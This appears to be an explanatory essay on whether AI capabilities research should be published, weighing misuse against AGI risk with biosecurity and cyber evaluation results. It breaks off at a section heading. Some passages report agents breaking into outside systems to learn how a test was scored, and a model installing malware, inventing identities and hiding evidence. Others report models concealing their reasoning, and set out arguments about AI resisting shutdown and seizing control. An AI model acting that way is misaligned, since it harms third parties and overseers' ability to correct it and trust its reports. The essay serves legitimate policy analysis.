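# Should AI capabilities research be published? Misuse, AGI and the case for withholding results

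## What is capabilities research, and what does withholding it mean?

Capabilities research is work that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power or data. For most of the 2010s, researchers published this work freely in conference papers and preprints (drafts posted online before peer review). People now disagree about whether they should continue. Some fear that criminals or hostile states will use the results. Others fear that each published advance hastens the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, and that it will arrive before anyone has learnt to control it. Defenders of openness answer that publication helps the people who build protections, keeps powerful companies answerable to outsiders, and would be nearly impossible to stop.

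Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, found that the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI supports both openness and restriction. Under one principle, it is prudent to restrict dissemination when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. Under another, AI research "should remain open and accessible to all".

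### Capabilities research and safety research

Anthropic's strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), describes capabilities research as work to make AI systems generally better at any task. Its examples include methods that make large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own) more efficient, and better algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Efficiency tends to turn into capability, even if the more efficient model looks no more impressive than the old one, because whoever has the method can use the saved computation for a larger model. Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for improvements in method that yield the same capability from less computation. Such progress matters a great deal to the publication debate because methods, unlike data centres, can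 be shared in a paper.

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, to understand them, or to limit the harm they do. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides it into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (making the system itself less hazardous) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the system's surroundings, including malicious applications). Two fairly pure examples of safety research are anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs.

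Some work is both safety and capabilities research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research, but acknowledges that it also has economic value and that people in the field disagree about the label. Hendrycks and Mazeika are more wary of this kind of work. They point out that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences over general tasks can amount to making the model more capable. They call such side effects "capabilities externalities".

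Anyone who proposes to publish safety work and withhold capabilities work therefore needs a way to tell them apart, and an author's own description is weak evidence. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how papers from safety teams or famous safety researchers are labelled safety work almost automatically, and how grant applicants have reason to present capability advances as safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers report how much a method improves both a safety score and stand-ins for general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. When they plotted anomaly detection against ImageNet accuracy, the two generally rose together, but it was possible to improve detection without much gain in accuracy. The test is sensible but limited, because it measures only what a method does as its developers use it, and a reader may later find another use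 for it.

### What a publication contains

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train a language model to the same test scores with half the computation. Even if it publishes only the fact that this works, a rival learns that such a method exists and can assign people to look for it. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes the corresponding danger with criminals as an attention hazard, in which someone who had never thought of using a cloned voice for fraud learns that it is possible.

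The laboratory can also publish the idea, an outline of the method that would let a competent team start its own experiments. If it publishes the training details as well (the settings, the quantities of data, the order of the steps, the attempts that failed), that team can skip much of the experimenting. How much it can skip depends on the scale of the training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites reports from industry practitioners that many ideas that do well in small trials work poorly in large ones. A team without these details would therefore struggle to learn what works in a large training run without paying for one.

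Code lets readers reproduce the work without reconstructing it from a written description. The data is what the model learned from, and it may be the most expensive thing to collect. The weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, in effect the finished model, so a reader who has them can skip the training. When a developer publishes them, the model has open weights. Anyone can then run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

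Measurements of what the system can do are different, because a table of test scores shows how far a laboratory has got but reveals little about how it got there. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness about capabilities as separate from openness about science and code. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but might also intensify the race between developers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for safety research, similarly separates openness about evidence from openness about capability in its four-level ladder of disclosure. This would let a team show the grounds for a safety claim while withholding material that could help someone do harm.

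### Degrees of withholding

Withholding means keeping back all or part of a result, temporarily or permanently, from some or all readers. Nearly all publications withhold something, so arguments about secrecy are about whether to withhold more or less. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers publish a fully runnable system every time, and that papers often lack the models, data and code needed to replicate the work easily. Bostrom notes that even the most open laboratory of his day could have gone further by installing permanent webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its meetings.

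Delaying publication is the mildest step. A laboratory can set a publication date, review the risk every couple of months, or wait for an event, such as another group publishing the same technique. Delay has long been common in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maker time to fix it before telling the public.

Redaction means publishing a result with some parts left out. The Face2Face paper described a technique for changing a person's facial expressions on video in real time, but the researchers did not release their code. Ovadya and Whittlestone report that three years later nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product, which they thought made harmful use far less likely. This is a single case, though, and the missing code may not be why no such product appeared.

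In a staged release, the developer publishes a result or model in steps, usually from weaker versions to stronger ones, leaving time between steps to watch for harm. OpenAI did this with its GPT-2 language model in 2019. Vetted access means sharing the sensitive part of a result only with approved recipients. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the possibility of sharing some results within a predetermined set of people and organisations that met standards of information security and ethics. At the time, researchers who received requests for their models often checked the applicants themselves, by what Ovadya and Whittlestone call "error-prone ad-hoc Googling".

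The most extreme form of withholding is permanent secrecy, which is how companies ordinarily treat trade secrets. The secrecy is intended to be permanent, but this can't be guaranteed. Staff and interns take ideas with them when they change employers, as Bostrom notes, and other groups may make the same discovery independently. The time they take to do so, called rediscovery time, limits how long even perfect secrecy can keep the knowledge from them.

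None of these measures stops the research. A laboratory that hides its cheaper training method still has the method and can use it to build its next model. To stop the research, scientists would have to decide against a project, or somebody would have to forbid it. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that assessing risk at the start of a project, as ethics boards do for experiments on people, might ease some of the pressure on publication decisions. They concede that this is hard in AI, where so much research aims at very general abilities.

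Governments could go further and restrict the research itself. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, a system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The agreement would monitor some research and ban other research. He lists 28 ways to check that countries comply, including review before publication, whistleblowers, inspections and resident auditors. The agreement covers research because limits on computer chips alone would leave developers free to progress through better algorithms and data. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research, ideally confined to work that raises general capabilities.

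### Two different worries

People who want results withheld often conflate two worries: misuse and progress toward AGI. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, a fraudster could immediately use a published tool that imitates a particular person's speech, but the tool brings AGI hardly any closer.

The worry about AGI applies even if nobody intends harm. A method that halves the cost of training is of little direct use to a fraudster, but every laboratory that reads about it can build it into its next model and so reach AGI sooner. People who hold this worry fear misalignment, in which a system pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it. They expect both dangers to be worse with superintelligence. Definitions of AGI vary, and the date at which people expect these dangers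 varies with the definition. The definition given at the start is close to Anthropic's wording about equalling or exceeding human performance at most intellectual tasks, whereas Bostrom writes about human-level and superintelligent systems together.

The misuse argument for withholding a result requires showing that publication would give people who mean harm something they could use, and that it would help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the considerations on each side, including counterfactual possession, the chance that someone would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. If fraudsters would have worked out a technique themselves or bought it from another gang, publishing it adds little to what they can do. The relevant evidence is about particular people and harms: records of attacks,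 tests of what unskilled users can do with and without the material, and how quickly defenders produce a remedy.

Even complete evidence of this kind could leave the worry about AGI unaddressed. Shevlane and Dafoe limit their analysis to intentional harm. Assessing the AGI worry also requires knowing how much of the field's progress depends on published methods, how long others would take to rediscover a withheld method, whether anyone would use the extra time to make systems safer, and how publication affects the gap between competitors. Bostrom expected slightly more openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development. He gave more weight to the possibility that shared methods would bring rivals level with one another, so that a leading developer could not pause for safety work without losing its lead.

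The two worries also concern different parts of a publication. Someone with little skill who means harm gains most from a finished tool or a set of weights. A frontier laboratory, one that builds the most capable models, has its own tools and weights, but it can learn from a competitor's ideas and training details. Removing the code from a paper may therefore hinder a fraudster for a while but do almost nothing to slow progress toward AGI.

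### From open preprints to closed laboratories

In the mid-2010s, the large companies shared their research much as universities do. Bostrom noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it as preprints, sometimes with the code, and that OpenAI had made openness part of its name. Google's *Attention Is All You Need* gave everyone, including OpenAI, a description of the transformer, the design on which later language models are based. By 2019, OpenAI was holding back the full GPT-2, and Google had announced that it reviewed research for possible abuse before sharing it. The larger change followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, reported that leading companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret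 and in some cases to stop publishing papers, with Meta the exception among the large developers.

The reasons for that change are harder to establish than the change itself. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities work because it did not want to speed up progress. A year later Albergotti reported that the company was holding back its capabilities findings for competitive reasons. Both may well be true, and either motive would look the same to outsiders. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2018 against using fears of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the danger required, and asked those who restricted their results to give their reasons in public.

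### Three positions

Supporters of a general halt want to stop the publication of all capabilities research, and some of them, like the drafters of the agreement that Scher examines, would also ban much of the research itself. Supporters of case-by-case withholding would weigh the risks and benefits of each result before deciding what to release, to whom and when. This approach is in keeping with the six recommendations in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. Supporters of openness by default would publish unless someone can show a serious and specific danger, because they expect openness to help science, defence and public scrutiny more than it helps attackers.

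Machine-learning researchers have been less absolute about openness than the field's customs might suggest. Those surveyed in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) thought the field should encourage the sharing of research but not require it. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to favour review before publication. The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed since.

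## How do the risks of today's models differ from the risks of AGI?

Misuse and misalignment are possible with both current models and AGI, which gives four kinds of risk. A person could misuse an AGI, and a system on sale today can do things its developers never wanted. Arguments about secrecy often mistakenly equate current risk with misuse and AGI risk with misalignment.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
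|---|---|---|
| **Today's models** | A criminal uses a model to break into a company's network and demands a ransom | During a test, an agent breaks into an outside company's systems, although nobody told it to |
| **AGI** | A small group with an obedient AGI takes over a country | An AGI with an aim nobody gave it takes control away from people and keeps it |

An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs or searching a network. Both events in the top row have happened, while those in the bottom row are predictions, and people disagree about how seriously to take them.

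Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, divides the risks more finely. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something harmful that the developer did not intend, such as giving a wrong answer that will survive human checking. "Knowingly" is used broadly and includes biases the system picked up in training. In a mistake, the system does not know that it is causing harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the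 harm. The four areas apply to AI in general and can overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the laboratory.

Shah and colleagues then set aside mistakes and structural risks. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and they think structural risks call for norms or institutions that a single developer can't supply. That is reasonable in a plan for one company, but structural risks matter a great deal to the publication debate. If laboratories race because they read each other's published results, no single paper is to blame. Their definition of misuse also excludes one of the cases that people fear most, a developer using its own AGI to seize power, because the developer would not be acting against its own wishes.

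### Biology: high test scores, few successes at the bench

Today's models score well on written tests. SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices helped by language models scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%.

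*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Of the participants, 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

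None of this involved laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage carries over to a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

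Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). People with models also tended to get through more steps of a task, even when they did not finish it. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a novice with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

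The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also simplified some of the work and left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

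One explanation for the gap between the tests and the trial is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause, based on the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to choose suitable pieces of DNA before assembling them. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

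So much of the failure came at the planning stage, which needs no manual skill and where the models frequently gave bad advice. The 41% may make the novices look more capable than they were, since people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. They expect a new trial to find more benefit, but nobody has run one yet. Novices may also not be the group to worry about most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers.

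Developers have acted before the evidence is settled. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A precaution taken because a company can't rule out a risk is weak evidence that the risk is real.

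### Cyberattacks: faster progress and fewer physical obstacles

A cyberattack needs no laboratory work, so a model can carry out far more of it alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked the length of the cyber tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI estimated at the end of 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gave a later estimate of 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. By then, two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had exceeded both trends. The estimates at the top end are uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more,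 and the newest models solved nearly all of them.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small company with weak defences. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had completed a much better protected range, in which the designers had planted no route for attackers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

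The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a configuration error initially gave them more access than the designers intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack, and that the network was small and had no real users or cloud services. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The results need not conflict, since the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". An official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, nonetheless thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

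In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Mathrubhumi describes that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed public access and tightened its internal controls.

The effect on actual crime is harder to measure. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects attackers to keep much the same goals but work faster and on a larger scale.

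Defenders told AISI that recent models had greatly improved their own search for flaws, which also bears on the case for secrecy. On AISI's measurements, open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four to six months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The NCSC official therefore expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A developer that keeps its model closed may delay wider access to similar capabilities by months rather than years.

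### How AGI could cause harm on a larger scale

The case for a different order of danger from AGI has three steps, and each depends on assumptions that a sceptic can reject.

Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems that do AI research would produce more and better AI systems, which would then do still more research. People would then have very little time to notice a problem and react. A late-2026 post from OpenAI makes a narrower forecast about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text. The post describes how OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems one after another once they passed a certain level of predictive accuracy. Its author thinks a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep pace.

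This is a developer's forecast about its own technology, and the evidence so far supports only part of it. The same post attributes most of OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 to long-term research and spending on computing, and a smaller part to automation. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also warned in December 2026 that systems might soon build themselves. But the AISI figures that ITPro cited in support measure how well models attack computers, which is a different skill from AI research, though the two may overlap.

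Shah and colleagues define AGI as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human ability, and they expect supervision to get harder the further systems surpass their supervisors. A person checking such a system's work could approve something harmful without recognising it, so Shah and colleagues plan to have other AI systems help with the checking.

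*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets out instrumental convergence, the usual explanation for why an AI system would act against people. Power, resources and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to take control from people, even if it had no hostility towards them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections. The first, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power, and that overthrowing humanity has downsides. They reply that these downsides would be small for a vastly superior system, and that more power always helps with an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure, unlike a limited one such as having fun tonight. The second objection is that training may produce a bundle of habits, each triggered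 by particular circumstances, instead of a system that single-mindedly pursues goals. They answer that any system worth calling AGI could plan, and a planner would recognise that power is useful. A bundle of habits might also include dangerous ones if those had worked well in training.

The reply to Sharadin is convincing only if the system is vastly superior to people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume this, since the AGI they describe is much better than people at all intellectual work and able to dominate humanity. Most writers would call that superintelligence. A system that merely matches skilled people would not be in that position, unless automated research improved it until it was. They claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would require extensive empirical evidence.

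Finally, nobody could undo the harm. When software fails today, people shut it down or restore a backup. A system that had taken control could prevent them from doing either, and if it had killed everyone, recovery would be impossible. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers can't wait to observe severe harm before preparing for it. They call this an "evidence dilemma" because preparation has to begin before there is clear evidence that systems are capable of such harm.

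An AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted would remove this danger, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that whoever controlled it might be able to subjugate everyone else. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, because a system that follows its operator's wishes more reliably is also more useful to an operator who wants to do harm.

### The two sets of risks compared

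The right-hand column of the table assumes that the argument for AGI-level risk is correct.

| | Today's models | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the harm** | Mostly people who mean harm, sometimes an agent that exceeds its task | The system itself, or whoever controls it |
| **Size** | From a single fraud to, at worst, an epidemic or a crippled public service | Up to human extinction or permanent loss of control |
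| **Reversibility** | Victims can often repair networks, but nobody can recall a contagious virus | Possibly none |
| **Chance to learn from failure** | Usually good, because people survive to study it | None after a takeover, perhaps some from smaller failures before it |
| **Do defenders gain from the same tool?** | Yes in cybersecurity, less clearly in biology | Only if their own system is aligned |
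| **Is a careful owner safe?** | Mostly, though less so when running capable agents | Not unless someone has learnt to align the system |

Risks in either column can be large or small, so size alone does not distinguish them. An engineered epidemic that began with advice from a present-day model could kill enormous numbers of people, and a minor failure of an AGI might harm nobody. The last row shows the difference that matters more for publication.

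### Which readers are dangerous?

Suppose a team discovers how to make models much better at finding flaws in a widely used type of software. The danger comes from readers who would use the method to attack. The team can publish after the software's makers have repaired the flaws, as is usual in computer security. Limiting access to vetted people until then makes sense because defenders and criminals are different people, and because the repair gives the delay a natural end.

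A cheaper training method helps rival laboratories most. Their staff don't want to hurt anyone and would pass any ordinary character check. If the argument for AGI-level risk is right, publishing the method where they can read it is still dangerous, because a well-meaning laboratory that builds a system it can't control endangers everyone else too.

AGI could also be misused, and if it is obedient, its owner's intentions matter more than ever. Withholding capabilities research might reduce the number of laboratories able to build AGI, but it would also concentrate power in those that remain. Publishing alignment research carries a risk too, because a method that helps a careful developer keep its system obedient would also help a dictator do so. Publishing all safety research and withholding all capabilities research therefore protects against misaligned AGI, but not necessarily against the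 misuse of AGI.

### AI as a normal technology

Some critics think the AGI column describes something that will not happen. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and other inventions that took decades to change society. They argue that laboratory progress turns into useful products slowly, and that organisations take even longer to change how they work. They also argue that capability alone does not confer power, because people decide what a system is allowed to do and are unlikely to hand over important decisions before it has proved reliable in less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and would rather strengthen defences throughout society than try to keep the technology from spreading.

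If they are right, the case for keeping cheaper training methods secret mostly disappears, but the familiar problem of misuse remains. The biology trial gives their view some support. Models that beat experts on written questions gave novices little measurable help with lab work, which is the kind of gap between test results and practical use that they describe.

The cyber results fit less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption. Models went from first completing an attack on a weakly defended range to repeatedly succeeding on a hardened one in about eight months, and criminals do not have to wait for a hospital or bank to reorganise itself around AI before attacking it. More importantly for AGI, slow adoption offers no protection against what happens inside the laboratory that builds the system, because the developer can use it to automate AI research even if nobody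 else adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that developers should limit what their systems can reach, as operators of dangerous machinery do. That is sound advice, but it makes safety depend on how well a few companies follow it.

### Harms that build up gradually

In "Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative", the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges the comparison by contrasting a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system with a slower route to catastrophe. In the second scenario, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption each do limited damage but together weaken trust and institutions, until a shock that society could otherwise have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

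This undermines the reassuring entries in the left-hand column. A company or a ministry can restore its network after an attack, but that does not mean a country can recover from any number of such attacks at once. There is also less chance to learn from failures when they happen faster than institutions can respond.

Her argument is about what could happen, and it is hard to say how far along such a path any society is. But it exposes a weakness in judging papers one at a time. A hundred papers on imitating voices or automating intrusions might together add a good deal of risk, even if no single paper adds enough to justify withholding it. An editor or review board that considered each paper alone would therefore approve them all.

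### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In 2026, AI developers' own agents broke into outside systems without authorisation. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Their main aim appeared to be finding out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

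Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos, without specific instruction, tried to install malicious software, invented identities to win people's approval and then tried to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped it after about an hour. The institute said it had not previously seen risks of autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting. The previous December, it had reported no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model it tested.

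No person intended these harms, so they were not misuse. It is less clear whether they were misalignment or mistakes. An agent in a badly configured test might treat a real company as part of the exercise, which would make the break-in a mistake under DeepMind's definition. The attempts to hide evidence look more like misalignment. People had also assigned the agents in the cyber evaluations to attack computers, so their conduct is weaker evidence of how a model would behave when asked to book a flight.

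The Hugging Face attack is evidence both for and against the larger argument. The agents seem to have broken in to get information about a test, a much more limited aim than taking over the world. But breaking into a system because it helps with some unrelated aim is what instrumental convergence predicts.

These cases also support the objection that today's risks and AGI's risks lie on one continuous scale. If misalignment already appears in a small and survivable form, developers can study it and improve their methods before the stakes rise. Shah and colleagues rely on a similar idea. They assume that AI's general ability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, so they expect to be able to test their safety methods as they go. This assumption does not limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time.

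Models can improve smoothly on one measure and unpredictably on another. The OpenAI post tracks how well successive models predict text, using log-perplexity, a score where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models have scored below 0.8. The post's author says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and expects more to appear near 0.7, including some that OpenAI may not be testing for.

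Developers also have to notice small failures to learn from them. According to Business Today, Axios reported that some advanced unreleased models conceal their reasoning or explain it misleadingly. The Axios report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Outsiders can't check the claim, but if it is true, early failures may become harder to see as the systems improve.

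The continuity objection therefore weakens the claim that AGI would give no warning, but it doesn't remove the difference in reversibility. Hugging Face survived the attack and could report it. The incidents also show that careful owners can cause harm without intending to. OpenAI and Anthropic had every reason to avoid breaking into other companies, but their agents did it anyway, in tests rather than in commercial products. According to Daily Sabah, an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anyone vetting recipients for a method that makes agents more capable would therefore need to ask how well they can contain an agent, as well as what they intend to do with the method.

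## Does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

The same paper can show a criminal how to carry out an attack and show a defender how to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe set out the factors that decide which effect is larger, so that researchers can assess them for one paper or a whole field. Their analysis covers only effects on security, so a paper that makes misuse a little worse might still be worth publishing for what it adds to science or the economy.

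### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers little when they would probably have had the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession"). If criminals share knowledge freely, a single discovery can supply all of them. Shevlane and Dafoe ask what policy would be best for the whole field, and deliberately ignore the chance that another researcher will publish the same result.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and skill. Work intended for defence can help attackers too. A forger can learn what to avoid from a description of how a detector recognises forged text.

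Publication therefore helps some attackers much more than others. It may not help a state with excellent scientists, which would have made the discovery itself, or a person with no training, who can't understand the paper. It most helps those in between, who can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The range of attackers whom publishing helps depends on the kind of knowledge published. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps even very capable attackers. Publishing a finished program that breaks into a computer when someone runs it extends the range down to people with hardly any skill. An AI paper may contain several kinds of knowledge, each of which helps a different range of attackers. The central idea is most useful to experts who had narrowly missed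 it, while the code and weights matter more to readers with less skill or money.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. A warning is valuable when it reveals an unnoticed weakness in a system with many hidden ones, but it adds little when a technology has a single obvious misuse. If the warning is new to them, its value also depends on how many more people start working on a defence because of it, and whether they have the resources to find one.

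Defenders who read published research may not find a good defence, because sometimes none exists. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for instance, does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter. A programmer can remove some weaknesses with a small change, but others are part of how the system works. Detecting an attack is sometimes enough, but some attacks are so powerful that detection doesn't help.

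Even a good defence has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can protect every visitor by changing the code once, but flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had come from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal and fixing them was usually much cheaper.

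### A formula and two worked cases

Shevlane and Dafoe describe their framework in words, but a short formula captures much of it. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker obtains the knowledge and manages to apply it, and let *d* be the share of the resulting harm that defences prevent. The expected harm is then proportional to *p*(1 − *d*). With 0 for the unpublished case and 1 for the published one, publication lowers harm when

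*p*₁(1 − *d*₁) < *p*₀(1 − *d*₀)

*p*₀ is larger when attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, and *p*₁ stays small when they can't apply it. How far *d*₁ rises above *d*₀ depends on how many people are looking for a defence, whether one exists and what it costs to spread. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

| | *p* | *d* | Remaining harm, *p*(1 − *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software flaw, unpublished** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
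| **Software flaw, published** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| **Voice-cloning method, unpublished** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| **Voice-cloning method, published** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.28 |

Publishing the software flaw triples the attacker's chance of using it, but harm still falls by two-thirds because most users install the fix. With voice cloning, the attacker's chance only doubles, yet harm rises by more than half because the available defences are weak. They prevent 30% of the harm and would have to prevent 55% for publication to leave the harm unchanged.

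The first case also depends on timing. If the researcher publishes before a repair exists, *p* rises to 0.6 while *d* stays at 0.1, and the remaining harm is 0.54, three times what it was under secrecy. This is why researchers usually tell the software's maker first. The formula leaves out differences between attackers and any effect of publication on the damage a successful attack does. It would need another term to cover a tool that let each fraudster call a thousand people instead of ten.

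### Why AI research differs from software flaws

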